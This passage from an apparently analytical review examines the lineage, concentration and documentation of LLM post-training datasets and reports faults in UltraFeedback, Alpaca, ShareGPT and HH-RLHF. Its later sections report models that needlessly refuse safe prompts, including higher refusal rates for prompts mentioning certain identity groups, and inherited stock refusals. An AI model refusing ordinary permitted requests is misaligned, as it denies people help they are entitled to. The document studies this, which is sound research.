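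A gap remains for general data, where the choice of seeds may matter. Cai and colleagues took the 25 best datasets for general ability on their leaderboard, while Li and colleagues sorted datasets by subject. A dataset can do well on general ability without being about general topics. When Cai and colleagues ranked 23 datasets by how much each helped the Qwen2.5 base model on general benchmarks, the mathematics dataset math-gpt-4o came first. For science, the recalculated figure is too high, so the two papers must also differ in some other way. Depth is only a rough number. Li and colleagues name OmniThought as the deepest dataset, at 9, but their own ancestry tables show OmniThought-0528 descending from it.

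### How concentrated the sources are

Cai and colleagues conclude from the density of their graph that repeated reuse of a small core has led to "strong systemic homogenization". But the number of edges per dataset only measures how many sources the average dataset has, and it would be just as high if every dataset drew on different sources.

A few giant collections also inflate the edge count. In the later graph, four datasets account for 314 of the 971 edges because they have long source lists: FineWeb (111 sources), xP3 (79), the Aya Collection (70) and P3 (54). FineWeb is web text for pretraining, and P3 and xP3 consist of older language tasks rewritten as prompts. Nearly a third of the edges therefore record the sources of these four datasets and have little to do with chat developers reusing each other's data.

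Cai and colleagues' ten science seeds trace back to 331 of the 411 datasets in their graph. This is weaker evidence of a common pool of data than it looks, because one ancestor with many ancestors of its own is enough to produce it. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled has 19 direct sources and, by the paper's count, 435 ancestors. That is more than the whole graph contains, so the count probably includes some datasets more than once.

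A better test of concentration is how many datasets draw directly on each source. Li and colleagues give these counts.

| Domain | Datasets in the graph | Most used sources, with the number of datasets built directly on each |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | MATH 19, GSM8K 14, NuminaMath 13 |
| Code | 98 | TACO 11, APPS 10, CodeContests 9 |
| General | 285 | FLAN 7, Alpaca 6, a copy of ShareGPT 5 |
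| Science | 44 | OpenThoughts-114k and four others, 3 each |

The three leading mathematics sources have 46 direct descendants between them. The three leading general sources have 18, although the graph contains almost three times as many general datasets as mathematics ones. *OpenDataArena* reports similar counts for mathematics, with 16 for MATH and 13 each for the other two leading sources. Mathematics datasets depend on a small core, which now includes NuminaMath, itself partly built from MATH and GSM8K. Code datasets depend on three collections of programming problems, largely from contests. Reuse in general chat is only modestly concentrated.

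Each group's choice of seeds probably exaggerates the concentration in mathematics. Cai and colleagues took theirs from a leaderboard whose mathematics benchmarks include GSM8K and a 500-question subset of MATH. A dataset made from the training questions of those two benchmarks has an advantage on such a leaderboard, so its ancestors were likely to appear often. Li and colleagues selected seeds by downloads, likes and citations, which favours datasets that other people already build on. A random sample of Hugging Face datasets might show much less concentration.

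For general chat, the graphs may miss the reuse that matters most. Cai and colleagues cover only SFT data so far, and Li and colleagues' seeds do not include UltraFeedback, the most widely used preference set. The counts of descendants are also incomplete. FLAN's seven descendants are only those found by searching backwards from 83 popular datasets, so the count omits any dataset that used FLAN but neither became popular nor was a source for a popular one.

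An edge also doesn't show how much data was reused. The edge from Self-Instruct to Alpaca represents 175 seed examples, while other edges represent a complete copy of the source. In mathematics, much of the reused material is questions, since developers often keep a problem and replace its solution. The graph has no edge between datasets that share only a teacher model, so two datasets that GPT-4 wrote from scratch count as unrelated roots.

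### Whether new sources are drying up

Li and colleagues also date each dataset in the graph. They count 41 new general-domain roots in 2024 and only 5 in 2025, and conclude that the supply of new general material has levelled off. Over the same period, new mathematics datasets with documented sources rose from 18 to 33, and new science ones from 6 to 12.

The fall is steep, but part of it must come from the method. A root enters the graph only if it is a seed or a seed descends from it. Other developers had a year or more to build on a root from 2024, but almost no time to build on one from late 2025. The method may also exaggerate the rise in derived datasets, because many of the seeds are themselves reasoning datasets from 2025. The dates contain errors as well. The paper places FineWeb in September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. Repeating the search in 2027 with new seeds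 would show whether 2025 really produced so little new general data. For now, the drop only gives reason to suspect that developers increasingly rework old material.

### The same examples by two routes

Lineage graphs are useful for finding datasets that include the same source twice. For example, the developers of Fast-Math-R1-SFT took data from both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already contained OpenR1-Math-220k. Even careful developers can miss this kind of overlap, because it comes from Light-R1-SFTData's own sources, which can't be inferred from its name.

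Longer detours are harder to notice. CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction reaches Code Alpaca through one intermediate dataset on one side and three on the other. (Benchmark test questions travel down the same paths.)

Li and colleagues counted examples whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly. Such duplicates exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 seeds, so about four in five of these popular datasets had almost no exact duplication. The highest rate, 46.48%, was in open-instruct-v1, a general collection from 2023. Three code datasets followed with 28%, 23% and 20%. The rates then dropped quickly, to 8% for CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction and 5.3% for Fast-Math-R1-SFT.

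Li and colleagues attribute the highest figure to open-instruct-v1 including Self-Instruct both directly and through Alpaca, but this is not quite right. Alpaca reused only the seed pairs, so it cannot have brought in a second copy of the rest. This kind of mistake is easy to make with a graph that shows which datasets were reused but not how much of each. Either the duplicates arrived some other way or the percentage measures something else, such as the share of examples that also appear in a source.

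Exact matching also misses a good deal of repetition. Light-R1-SFTData receives NuminaMath problems through both OpenR1-Math-220k and OpenThoughts-114k. If DeepSeek-R1 answered the same problem separately for each, the two solutions will be worded differently and won't count as duplicates, even though a model trained on both sees the problem twice. The percentages are therefore a minimum, and they measure repetition only within a single dataset. Two models can share data without any such repetition if their developers chose different datasets with a common ancestor.

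### Tracing the rows themselves

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot recover a source that a dataset's creators did not document. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much this matters. It compares the data directly, tracing the individual problems in 13 mathematics datasets for RLVR and in their source collections.

They gave each problem a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts, and went through the datasets in order of release to find where each problem first appeared. For problems without an exact match, they searched for similar wording and checked the matches by hand. If more than 1% still had no origin, they looked for datasets they had overlooked and started again. They traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million problems to 20 original sources.

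Five of these sources, all components of NuminaMath, supply 70% of the problems: Chinese school exercises, olympiad problems, a mathematics forum and two synthetic sets. The pool includes NuminaMath itself, so the 70% overstates how much the RLVR datasets took from it. Still, Huang and colleagues find that most RLVR datasets are variants of a few shared sources and that few add anything new. One exception is DeepMath-103K, which added problems from Stack Exchange forums. Later datasets rarely used those problems, so a lack of available material does not fully explain the lack of variety.

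Later datasets reused a substantial part of two smaller sources, a set of worked problems called STILL-1 and a collection of olympiad problems, without explicit attribution. A graph built from documentation would miss these links, so such graphs probably understate the overlap, at least in mathematics. This works against the bias from choosing popular seeds.

This is the strongest evidence of concentration in any type of post-training data. But RLVR data should constrain models least, because it has no worked responses for them to imitate. Tracing SFT responses row by row in the same way would be more informative about shared habits.

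### Sampling from the roots

If derived datasets keep repeating the same material, a developer could sample from the roots instead. Li and colleagues tried this, starting with the 212 roots in their graph. They dropped those that nobody had built on and kept 31 in subjects that developers commonly train for, such as mathematics, code and science. These contained about 8.7 million examples. Removing non-English text, very short and very long examples, and near-duplicates left 570,000 prompts.

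They compared the diversity of these prompts with that of eight existing datasets, mainly by the Vendi score. An embedding model turns each of $N$ prompts into a list of numbers, and the similarity of every pair goes into an $N \times N$ table. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $N$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

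The score can be read as the effective number of distinct prompts. Ten identical prompts score 1, ten completely unrelated prompts score 10, and five copies each of two unrelated prompts score 2.

The root-based set scored highest, at 452.44, followed by OpenHermes 2.5 (437.76), Hercules v1 (397.33) and the Tülu 3 SFT mixture (375.78), which is much larger than the root-based set. OpenThoughts3 scored only 133.26 with 1.2 million prompts, but it is a reasoning dataset, so its narrower range is expected.

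The lead over OpenHermes 2.5 is about 3%, and Li and colleagues report no margin of error. The method should easily beat a dataset like this, which mixes 19 direct sources, many of them derived from others. OpenHermes 2.5's high score suggests that a compilation of reused data can still cover a wide range of topics. Some of the lead may also come from cleaning, since Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their own set but used the Tülu 3 mixture at its full published size. A fairer test would clean a random sample of derived datasets in the same way and score the result.

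Several of the 31 roots are not independent sources either. The same paper ranks one of them, Python-Code-23k-ShareGPT, fourth for duplication from overlapping sources. Another, GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, consists largely of GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's prompts, and a third, Code Alpaca, is an imitation of Alpaca.

Li and colleagues measured only the prompts and report no model trained on them, so it is unknown whether models tuned on such a set would give more varied answers or differ more from models tuned on other data. Across the training runs in *OpenDataArena*, ratings of the prompt alone mostly had a weak or negative correlation with benchmark scores, while ratings of prompt and response together correlated more positively. Those ratings covered qualities such as clarity and difficulty, not diversity, but the results suggest caution about looking only at prompts, since responses matter a great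 deal in SFT.

Huang and colleagues trained models on a dataset they had designed with the help of their tracing. They took DAPO-Math-17k, a popular RLVR set, removed problems that overlapped with benchmarks, and replaced them with the neglected Stack Exchange problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks was 15.7, against 15.0 for the cleaned original. With the 8-billion-parameter model it was 29.6 against 29.3, but elsewhere in the paper the cleaned original also scores 29.6, so the larger model may not have gained. They had also screened the new problems for how much a model could learn from them, which could explain the smaller model's gain regardless of where the problems came from. The experiment compared only accuracy and did not test whether the two sets of problems led models to make different mistakes.

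## What model pages on Hugging Face show, and what they leave out

Dataset ancestries show what went into a dataset, but not how many models were trained on it. The obvious place to look for that is Hugging Face, where every public model has its own page. The page consists of a short structured record and a model card, which is a free-text description of the model. The record lists the model's task, licence, languages, creation date, likes and downloads. It can also include tags, such as one for each dataset used in training and one for the base model or other model that the developer started from. Hugging Face counts the downloads itself, but it relies on uploaders to list the datasets, licence and starting model, and many leave these blank.

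### Family trees

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and the text of the model cards, which about two thirds of them had. A model's tags can name the model it was made from, and these links between child and parent form a family tree. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 children, five are fine-tunes, which had further training, and 13 are quantized copies, which store the parameters at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tunes, have descendants. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

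To test whether relatives resemble each other, Laufer and colleagues turned each record into a list of numbers $v$, one for each common term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that record and rarely in others. The similarity of two records is then

$$\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

which is 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The researchers sampled pairs of models connected by fine-tuning, such as siblings, cousins, and parents and children, and compared them with random pairs. Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, siblings were more like each other than like their parent. If each child inherited its parent's traits with a few random changes, the opposite should happen, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes. Laufer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes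 models in a consistent direction.

These results come from the text on the pages, though, and don't directly measure how the models answer questions. Some of the similarity between siblings may also come from how the pages are made. About 30% of derived models have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", so two siblings can look alike because their developers used the same training software. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent, which the parent's own page lacks. If the comparison kept that tag, it would make siblings look more alike, although Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern when they compared the cards instead. Shared post-training data could also make sibling pages more alike, but Laufer and colleagues did not separate its effect from these others.

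Licences differed between parent and child models in 15% of 320,065 cases, and where they differed, the child's tended to be more permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and must accompany every derived model. When the child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such terms. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence. The licence label on a fine-tuned model is therefore a poor guide to the terms of the models and data it was built from.

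Language lists narrowed as well, with base models often listing many languages and their descendants one or a few, usually English. Laufer and colleagues measured the change from parent to child as 1 minus the ratio of languages both list to languages either lists. If a parent lists English, French and German and its child lists only English, the change is $1 - 1/3$, or two thirds. A popular English tuning set could contribute to this narrowing, but so could demand for English products, and developers may not list every language that still works.

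Model cards also got shorter from parent to child, by about 5,000 characters, and a parent's card was on average roughly twice as long as its child's. This makes post-training data harder to trace, because fine-tuned models introduce most of it and their pages tend to contain the least information.

### How many pages name their data

*How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) found a dataset tag on 22,572 of 159,132 models, or 14%. Researchers often cite this as the share of models that disclose their training data, but it measures only the use of tags. The records were also collected in February 2023, before Alpaca, UltraFeedback or anything built on them had appeared. When Pepe and colleagues read the cards of 389 of the most downloaded models by hand, 226 (58%) gave some information about training data, and only 143 of those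 had a tag. (The paper's own summary gives 61% instead of 58%.) Among the language models in the sample, 70% gave some information about training data.

Another common figure is that 96% of models have at least one missing or incorrect key field. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) credits it to *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.82 million models as they stood on 25 June 2025. The 96% includes models with any faulty key field, so it doesn't show how many pages omit datasets.

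*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found dataset tags on 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models listed on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. That is about 136,000 models, six times as many as in February 2023, but the total number of models on the hub had grown twelvefold over the same period.

A percentage calculated over all models gives a lot of weight to models that hardly anyone uses. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026. Removing those less than six months old or smaller than 300 MiB left 967,002, of which only 66,909 had two or more likes. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) looked at 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that 39% listed datasets and 73% listed a licence.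 So the models that people download are much better documented than the hub as a whole, but most of them still don't list their data in machine-readable form.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the trend. The study uses Hugging Face's weekly download logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and covers the 200 most downloaded models of each week. These 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators checked each model's card and paper for its training data. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models in two of the study's categories.

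| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and publicly available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| No information | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

Longpre and colleagues' table shows that about 57% of downloads in 2025 went to models that disclosed something about their data, even if only in general terms. In their discussion, however, they describe the fall from 79% to 39% as a fall in models that disclose *any* information.

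The annotation rules also account for part of the trend. For a model derived from another, annotators considered only the data used to derive it. If the page named no additional data, they recorded "not disclosed", even if the parent model's data was fully public. Quantized copies fall easily into this category because making one often requires no new training. Their share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Even if all of them were recorded as undisclosed, the undisclosed share of the remaining downloads would still have risen, from about 29% to 35%. The decline in disclosure is therefore probably real, but smaller than in the headline figures.

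The fall in disclosure also covers models other than chat models. Up to 2022, most downloads were of small text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for search or classification. In 2025, text-generation models made up only a fifth of downloads, and the rest were for images, speech, search and other purposes. This change in the kinds of models people download may account for some of the fall in disclosure.

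### Why dataset tags do not add up to a count of models

Filtering the hub by dataset tag gives the number of model pages that name a dataset, such as UltraFeedback, UltraChat 200k, OpenHermes 2.5, Alpaca, the Tülu 3 mixture or OpenThoughts. That number can be lower or higher than the number of models trained on the dataset.

Suppose a developer tunes a model on UltraFeedback and tags it correctly. Other users then upload three quantized copies, a further fine-tune on medical questions, and a merge, which combines the model's parameters with those of another. UltraFeedback has influenced the parameters behind all six pages, but there are only three distinct models: the original, the fine-tune and the merge. A search for UltraFeedback doesn't show this. It finds one page if the other users don't repeat the tag. If only the quantized copies keep the tag, it finds four pages for nearly identical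 models, all from the one training run that used the dataset.

Copies of this kind are a large part of what people download. Longpre and colleagues find that three organisations that mainly convert models into more convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Merges made up a much smaller share, 1.3% of downloads in 2025. They are harder to trace because they have two or more parents, so Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of relatives.

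Copies can also inflate estimates of how alike models are. A quantized copy is almost the same model as the original, so a survey that sampled pages at random and included such pairs would find a great deal of similarity that had little to do with developers choosing the same dataset.

Dataset names are another source of error. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names on the pages they studied and could match only 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub. Matching often failed because the name left out the account that published the dataset. A bare name like "alpaca" might refer to the original or to any of several cleaned or translated versions. The most frequently declared dataset in Laufer and colleagues' records is "imagefolder", the name of a software routine for loading a folder of pictures, which doesn't identify the pictures used.

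Even a complete and correct model page doesn't show which datasets a training mixture was built from. SmolTalk, for example, includes part of OpenHermes 2.5, but a model trained on SmolTalk and tagged only with SmolTalk won't appear in a search for OpenHermes 2.5. Correcting for this would require tracing the ancestry of each dataset as well as that of each model.

Researchers can recover some of the missing links between models and datasets. Jewitt and colleagues took every model with at least one like, plus the ancestors of those models, for a total of 152,246, and assigned each model the dataset tags of its ancestors. This connected 39,942 of them, or 26%, to at least one identifiable dataset. The method can fill in tags that a fine-tune doesn't repeat from its parent, but only if the fine-tune links to its parent and at least one ancestor has a dataset tag.

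Another approach is to have a language model read the card. *PeaTMOSS* (2024) used one on models with more than 50 downloads and found 8,829 links between models. This approach can find datasets that the card mentions but doesn't tag, which Pepe and colleagues' manual check suggests are common, but it can't find what the card omits. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) filled in missing fields by combining tags with the model's configuration file, which lists features like the number of layers and vocabulary size. These features can narrow down the base model, but two models tuned from the same base on different datasets would usually have the same values.

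It's also unclear how typical tagged models are. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences along the chain from dataset to application, notes that licence compliance may be better or worse among models that declare their data than among the rest. Tagged models may also make reliance on public datasets look more common than it is, for the same reason that published training reports may.

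Dataset pages are no better documented. *HuggingGraph* (2025) reports more than 450,000 datasets on the hub at the end of June 2025. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined 554,300 datasets there and found that only 12.9% stated their intended task and 10.2% their language. The hub's labels are therefore not enough even to list all its post-training datasets.

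### Concentration of base models

Base models are easier to trace than datasets. Jewitt and colleagues found a base model tag on 29.6% of pages, about four times as many as had a dataset tag. This difference alone can make shared base models look more important than shared data.

Laufer and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the choice of starting model is. They recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links and 119,795,843 pairs of siblings. If parent $i$ has $n_i$ fine-tuned children and there are $N$ fine-tunes in total, the chance that two fine-tunes picked at random have the same parent is

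$$\frac{\sum_i \binom{n_i}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}} = \frac{119{,}795{,}843}{18{,}254{,}159{,}056} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 1 in 152. The choice of parent is as concentrated as it would be if 152 equally popular models had produced all 191,072 fine-tunes.

The calculation probably understates concentration among chat models. It covers every kind of model on the hub, including image and speech models, which aren't alternatives to chat models as starting points. It also treats closely related models as unrelated. Laufer and colleagues count the 0.5- and 1.8-billion-parameter sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as separate families because neither page names the other as its parent. Developers who start from different sizes may still inherit much the same pretraining data, and perhaps the same private post-training data if they start from the versions Alibaba has already tuned.

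Longpre and colleagues instead measured concentration in downloads, using a similar index from economics that sums the squares of market shares. They counted only downloads of models less than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that few people still use. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Concentration then fell as volunteers and small groups began adapting image generators, and it started to rise again in 2025.

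By then the leading developers had changed. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen 4.6%. China as a whole had 17.1%, ahead of the United States with 15.8%. These figures understate the reach of the most popular base models, because downloads are counted under the account that uploaded the file. The top account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% and repackages other developers' models. The ten most downloaded models of that year include a repackaged Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and a repackaged Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion, at about 1% each.

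The same records can't provide a comparable figure for datasets because so few pages name their data. The datasets with the widest reach in *Don't Trust the Label* include ImageNet (pictures), The Pile (general text) and BookCorpus (books), none of which is a post-training dataset. Lineage graphs do show which post-training datasets other datasets draw on. MATH, for example, has 19 direct descendants. But the graphs don't show how many models trained on those descendants.

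Models often share both a base model and post-training data, so counting each kind of concentration separately would not show which one makes them alike. Zephyr, for example, was made by training Mistral 7B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, so any model fine-tuned from Zephyr inherits the effects of the base model and both datasets. Comparing these descendants could show that they are alike, but not whether Mistral's pretraining or the shared tuning data made them so. Separating the two effects requires experiments that vary the base model and the data independently.

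## Case reports: errors and biases found inside widely used datasets

When many models train on one dataset, a fault in it can reach all of them. Since 2023, researchers and volunteers have documented several such faults, some affecting a few thousand rows and others a large part of the data. Even when a case report proves that a model was trained on a faulty dataset, measuring how much the fault changed the model's behaviour requires training the same model on a corrected copy, which people have done for only some of the known faults.

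### UltraFeedback's overall scores

GPT-4 rated each response in UltraFeedback on the four scales that Tülu 3 later reused, and also wrote a critique with an overall score of up to 10. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* reports more than a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on 250,000 conversations. When Hugging Face prepared the data for Zephyr, it used the overall score to pick the "chosen" response to each prompt.

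In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the chosen responses by score and read those at the top. Some were plainly bad, and GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, yet their scores were usually 10. This pattern is consistent with scores of 1 being recorded as 10. On Hugging Face, dvilasuero reports that the team first found hundreds of these cases and then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000.

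A response wrongly scored 10 beats or ties every other response to the same prompt, so it will nearly always be the chosen one. If each faulty score belonged to a different prompt, a bad answer ranked first for about 3% of UltraFeedback's prompts.

Argilla reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and the Zephyr team. For its own corrected version, it ignored the overall score and chose the response with the highest average of the four ratings. It then used Zephyr's recipe to train a model called Notus on the new pairs. According to Argilla, Notus did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, and on LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests. The two models tied on MT-Bench, which is also judged by a language model.

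This looks like a clean before-and-after comparison, but the new rule changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts, and the fault can explain only a small part of that. Nearly all the changed labels come from two scoring methods that disagree even when both work as intended. So Notus shows that the choice of score matters, and leaves open how much the 2,000 bad scores had hurt Zephyr. As dvilasuero notes, the fair test would compare the average ratings with repaired overall scores. (UltraFeedback also contained prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark, which is a contamination problem and has nothing to do with the scores.)

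Doubtful labels are common in preference data even without a bug. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored the pairs in five public datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 preference mixture and two others, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining pairs aren't all mislabeled, since some contain nearly identical responses and the reward model was itself trained on other preference datasets.

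Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner mixture from all five. Their first version kept only pairs with a well-written prompt and a preference order that matched the reward model's, among other filters. It raised the average over 14 benchmarks, compared with the Tülu 3 mixture, from 53.96 to 54.16 for a Llama 3.1 8B model and from 59.56 to 60.48 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The team then adjusted the mix of tasks by adding 20,000 examples, mainly of mathematics and code, which took the averages to 56.04 and 62.05. Most of the gain therefore came in this second step.

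### Alpaca's answers and ShareGPT's refusals

A volunteer known as gururise led an effort to clean up Alpaca. The project found made-up facts, several instructions merged into one, empty outputs and wrong answers, according to SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned* page. Alpaca-LoRA, a project for reproducing Alpaca cheaply, soon made a cleaned file the default in its training script, according to a copy of its code hosted by Hack Liberty. PyTorch's library for tuning language models also includes a loader for a cleaned version, documented on the *alpaca_cleaned_dataset* page.

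Defaults like these help later users, but they don't correct either the models already trained on the original or the datasets derived from it. GPT4-Alpaca, for instance, keeps Alpaca's prompts and replaces the answers with GPT-4's. This can fix a wrong or empty answer, but not a prompt that merges two instructions.

Wang and colleagues trained the same LLaMA 13B model on Alpaca with its original answers and on GPT4-Alpaca, which replaces them with GPT-4's. The average over six tests rose from 29.0 with the original answers to 37.6 with GPT-4's. Most of that gain comes from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 21.9% to 63.1%. The average of the other five tests rose only from 30.4 to 32.5, and the score on TyDiQA, which tests question answering in many languages, fell from 31.1 to 23.5. Better answers clearly changed the model, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of correcting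 errors, because GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long.

AlpaGasus, another filtered version from 2023, left out far more examples than the volunteers' version. Its developers had ChatGPT score every Alpaca example out of 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on these examples beat the original Alpaca model in comparisons judged by GPT-4. This suggests that most of Alpaca was unnecessary, although OpenAI made both the model that filtered the data and the model that judged the results. The 43,000 discarded examples weren't all wrong, so their number is a poor measure of Alpaca's error rate.

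The responses in ShareGPT are ChatGPT's replies to users, including refusals and boilerplate such as "As an AI language model". SFT trains a new model to imitate these phrases, whether or not they suit it. A model connected to a search tool may still tell users that it can't browse the web, because ChatGPT couldn't when the conversations took place.

Wang and colleagues used a copy of ShareGPT from an anonymous Hugging Face account, which also offers a version without replies containing "I'm sorry, but". Filtering by phrase is crude, since an apology may also introduce a useful request for clarification. It can also remove a lot of data: dropping stock refusals removed about 12% of the small-agent project's public examples, though these came from newer datasets. ShareGPT had a high average in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but none of the six tests measured needless refusals, so the result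 doesn't show that the boilerplate is harmless.

### Label noise in HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, from 2022, is older than any of these and relies on human judgement. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Paid crowdworkers talked with a model and received two responses at a time. For the helpful part, they asked for advice and picked the more helpful response. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response. The training set has about 161,000 pairs of responses.

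Even at the start, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for the doubtful labels by training ten reward models on the data, each in a different random order. For a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, they averaged the difference between the scores $s_m$ that the ten models gave:

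$$\bar d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(s_m(c) - s_m(r)\big)$$

A negative $\bar d$ means that the reward models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. This happened for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4 tended to agree with the reward models. On validation data, it agreed with the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest $\bar d$ and for only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

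The suspect labels also harmed reward models trained on them. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained new models on only the lowest-scoring tenth of the data, or only the next tenth, the models did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels improved the results. The researchers published HH-RLHF with the preference strengths attached so that later users can reverse, soften or drop the weak labels. However, a label can score low because someone made a mistake or because it reflects a minority taste, and users can't tell which from the score.

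Human checks give similar numbers. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), three lab members relabelled 160 random pairs. By majority vote, they preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and found both responses bad in another 25%. In one conversation, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response offered more board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. The original crowdworkers could not mark both responses as bad, so their labels for such pairs may be close to random. The three relabellers also disagreed with each other fairly often (their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so some of their disagreement with the original labels is a difference of opinion.

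A response chosen as the better of two can still be false or harmful. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and found that more than 40% of the chosen answers were incorrect. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmlessness part. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative. Only one person read each response, so the exact shares are uncertain.

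More than 200 models on Hugging Face are listed as trained on HH-RLHF, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. To test what models learn from the dataset, they used it to train three older base models that had little or no safety training, applying SFT and DPO. They then counted refusals on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. The table gives the refusal rate as a percentage, first for safe prompts and then for unsafe ones.

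| Base model | Helpful part only | Whole dataset | Whole dataset without identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

The same data shifted three different base models in the same direction, as a dataset monoculture would on a larger scale. The size of the shift varied, and Pythia refused safe prompts about half as often as GPT-2. Some of the counted refusals were expressions of confusion, because a program identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had learned to apologise for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the whole dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues think the probable cause is the many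 failed responses among the dataset's chosen responses.

The last column concerns the uneven distribution of identity terms in HH-RLHF. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where people were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Removing every prompt that contained any of 50 identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT but not for Pythia. The associations in the data probably explain part of the problem, although removing prompts also shrinks the dataset, which may itself affect refusals.

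*RLTHF* (2025) provides the cleanest before-and-after test of the labels themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with its predictions, and ran DPO on both versions from the same Qwen2.5 3B model. With the original labels, the DPO model beat the SFT model it started from in only 51.0% of comparisons, so training had barely improved it. With the reversed labels, it won 55.7%. Reversing 20% of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries in the same way raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, and it may share the reward model's preferences. If so, reversing the labels made the data more conventional as well as cleaner.

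Random mistakes are less harmful than one might expect from these percentages. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models kept most of their accuracy after the researchers reversed 30% of the labels at random, and those trained on UltraFeedback were especially robust. Random errors partly cancel out because they point in different directions, unlike systematic errors, which are also the most likely to make models alike.

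### Models that misname their maker

Some models name another company as their developer. This error is useful evidence of inherited data, because developers have no reason to train a model to make it. ShareGPT and many later datasets contain conversations in which an OpenAI model answers questions about itself, and a model trained on them can reproduce those answers.

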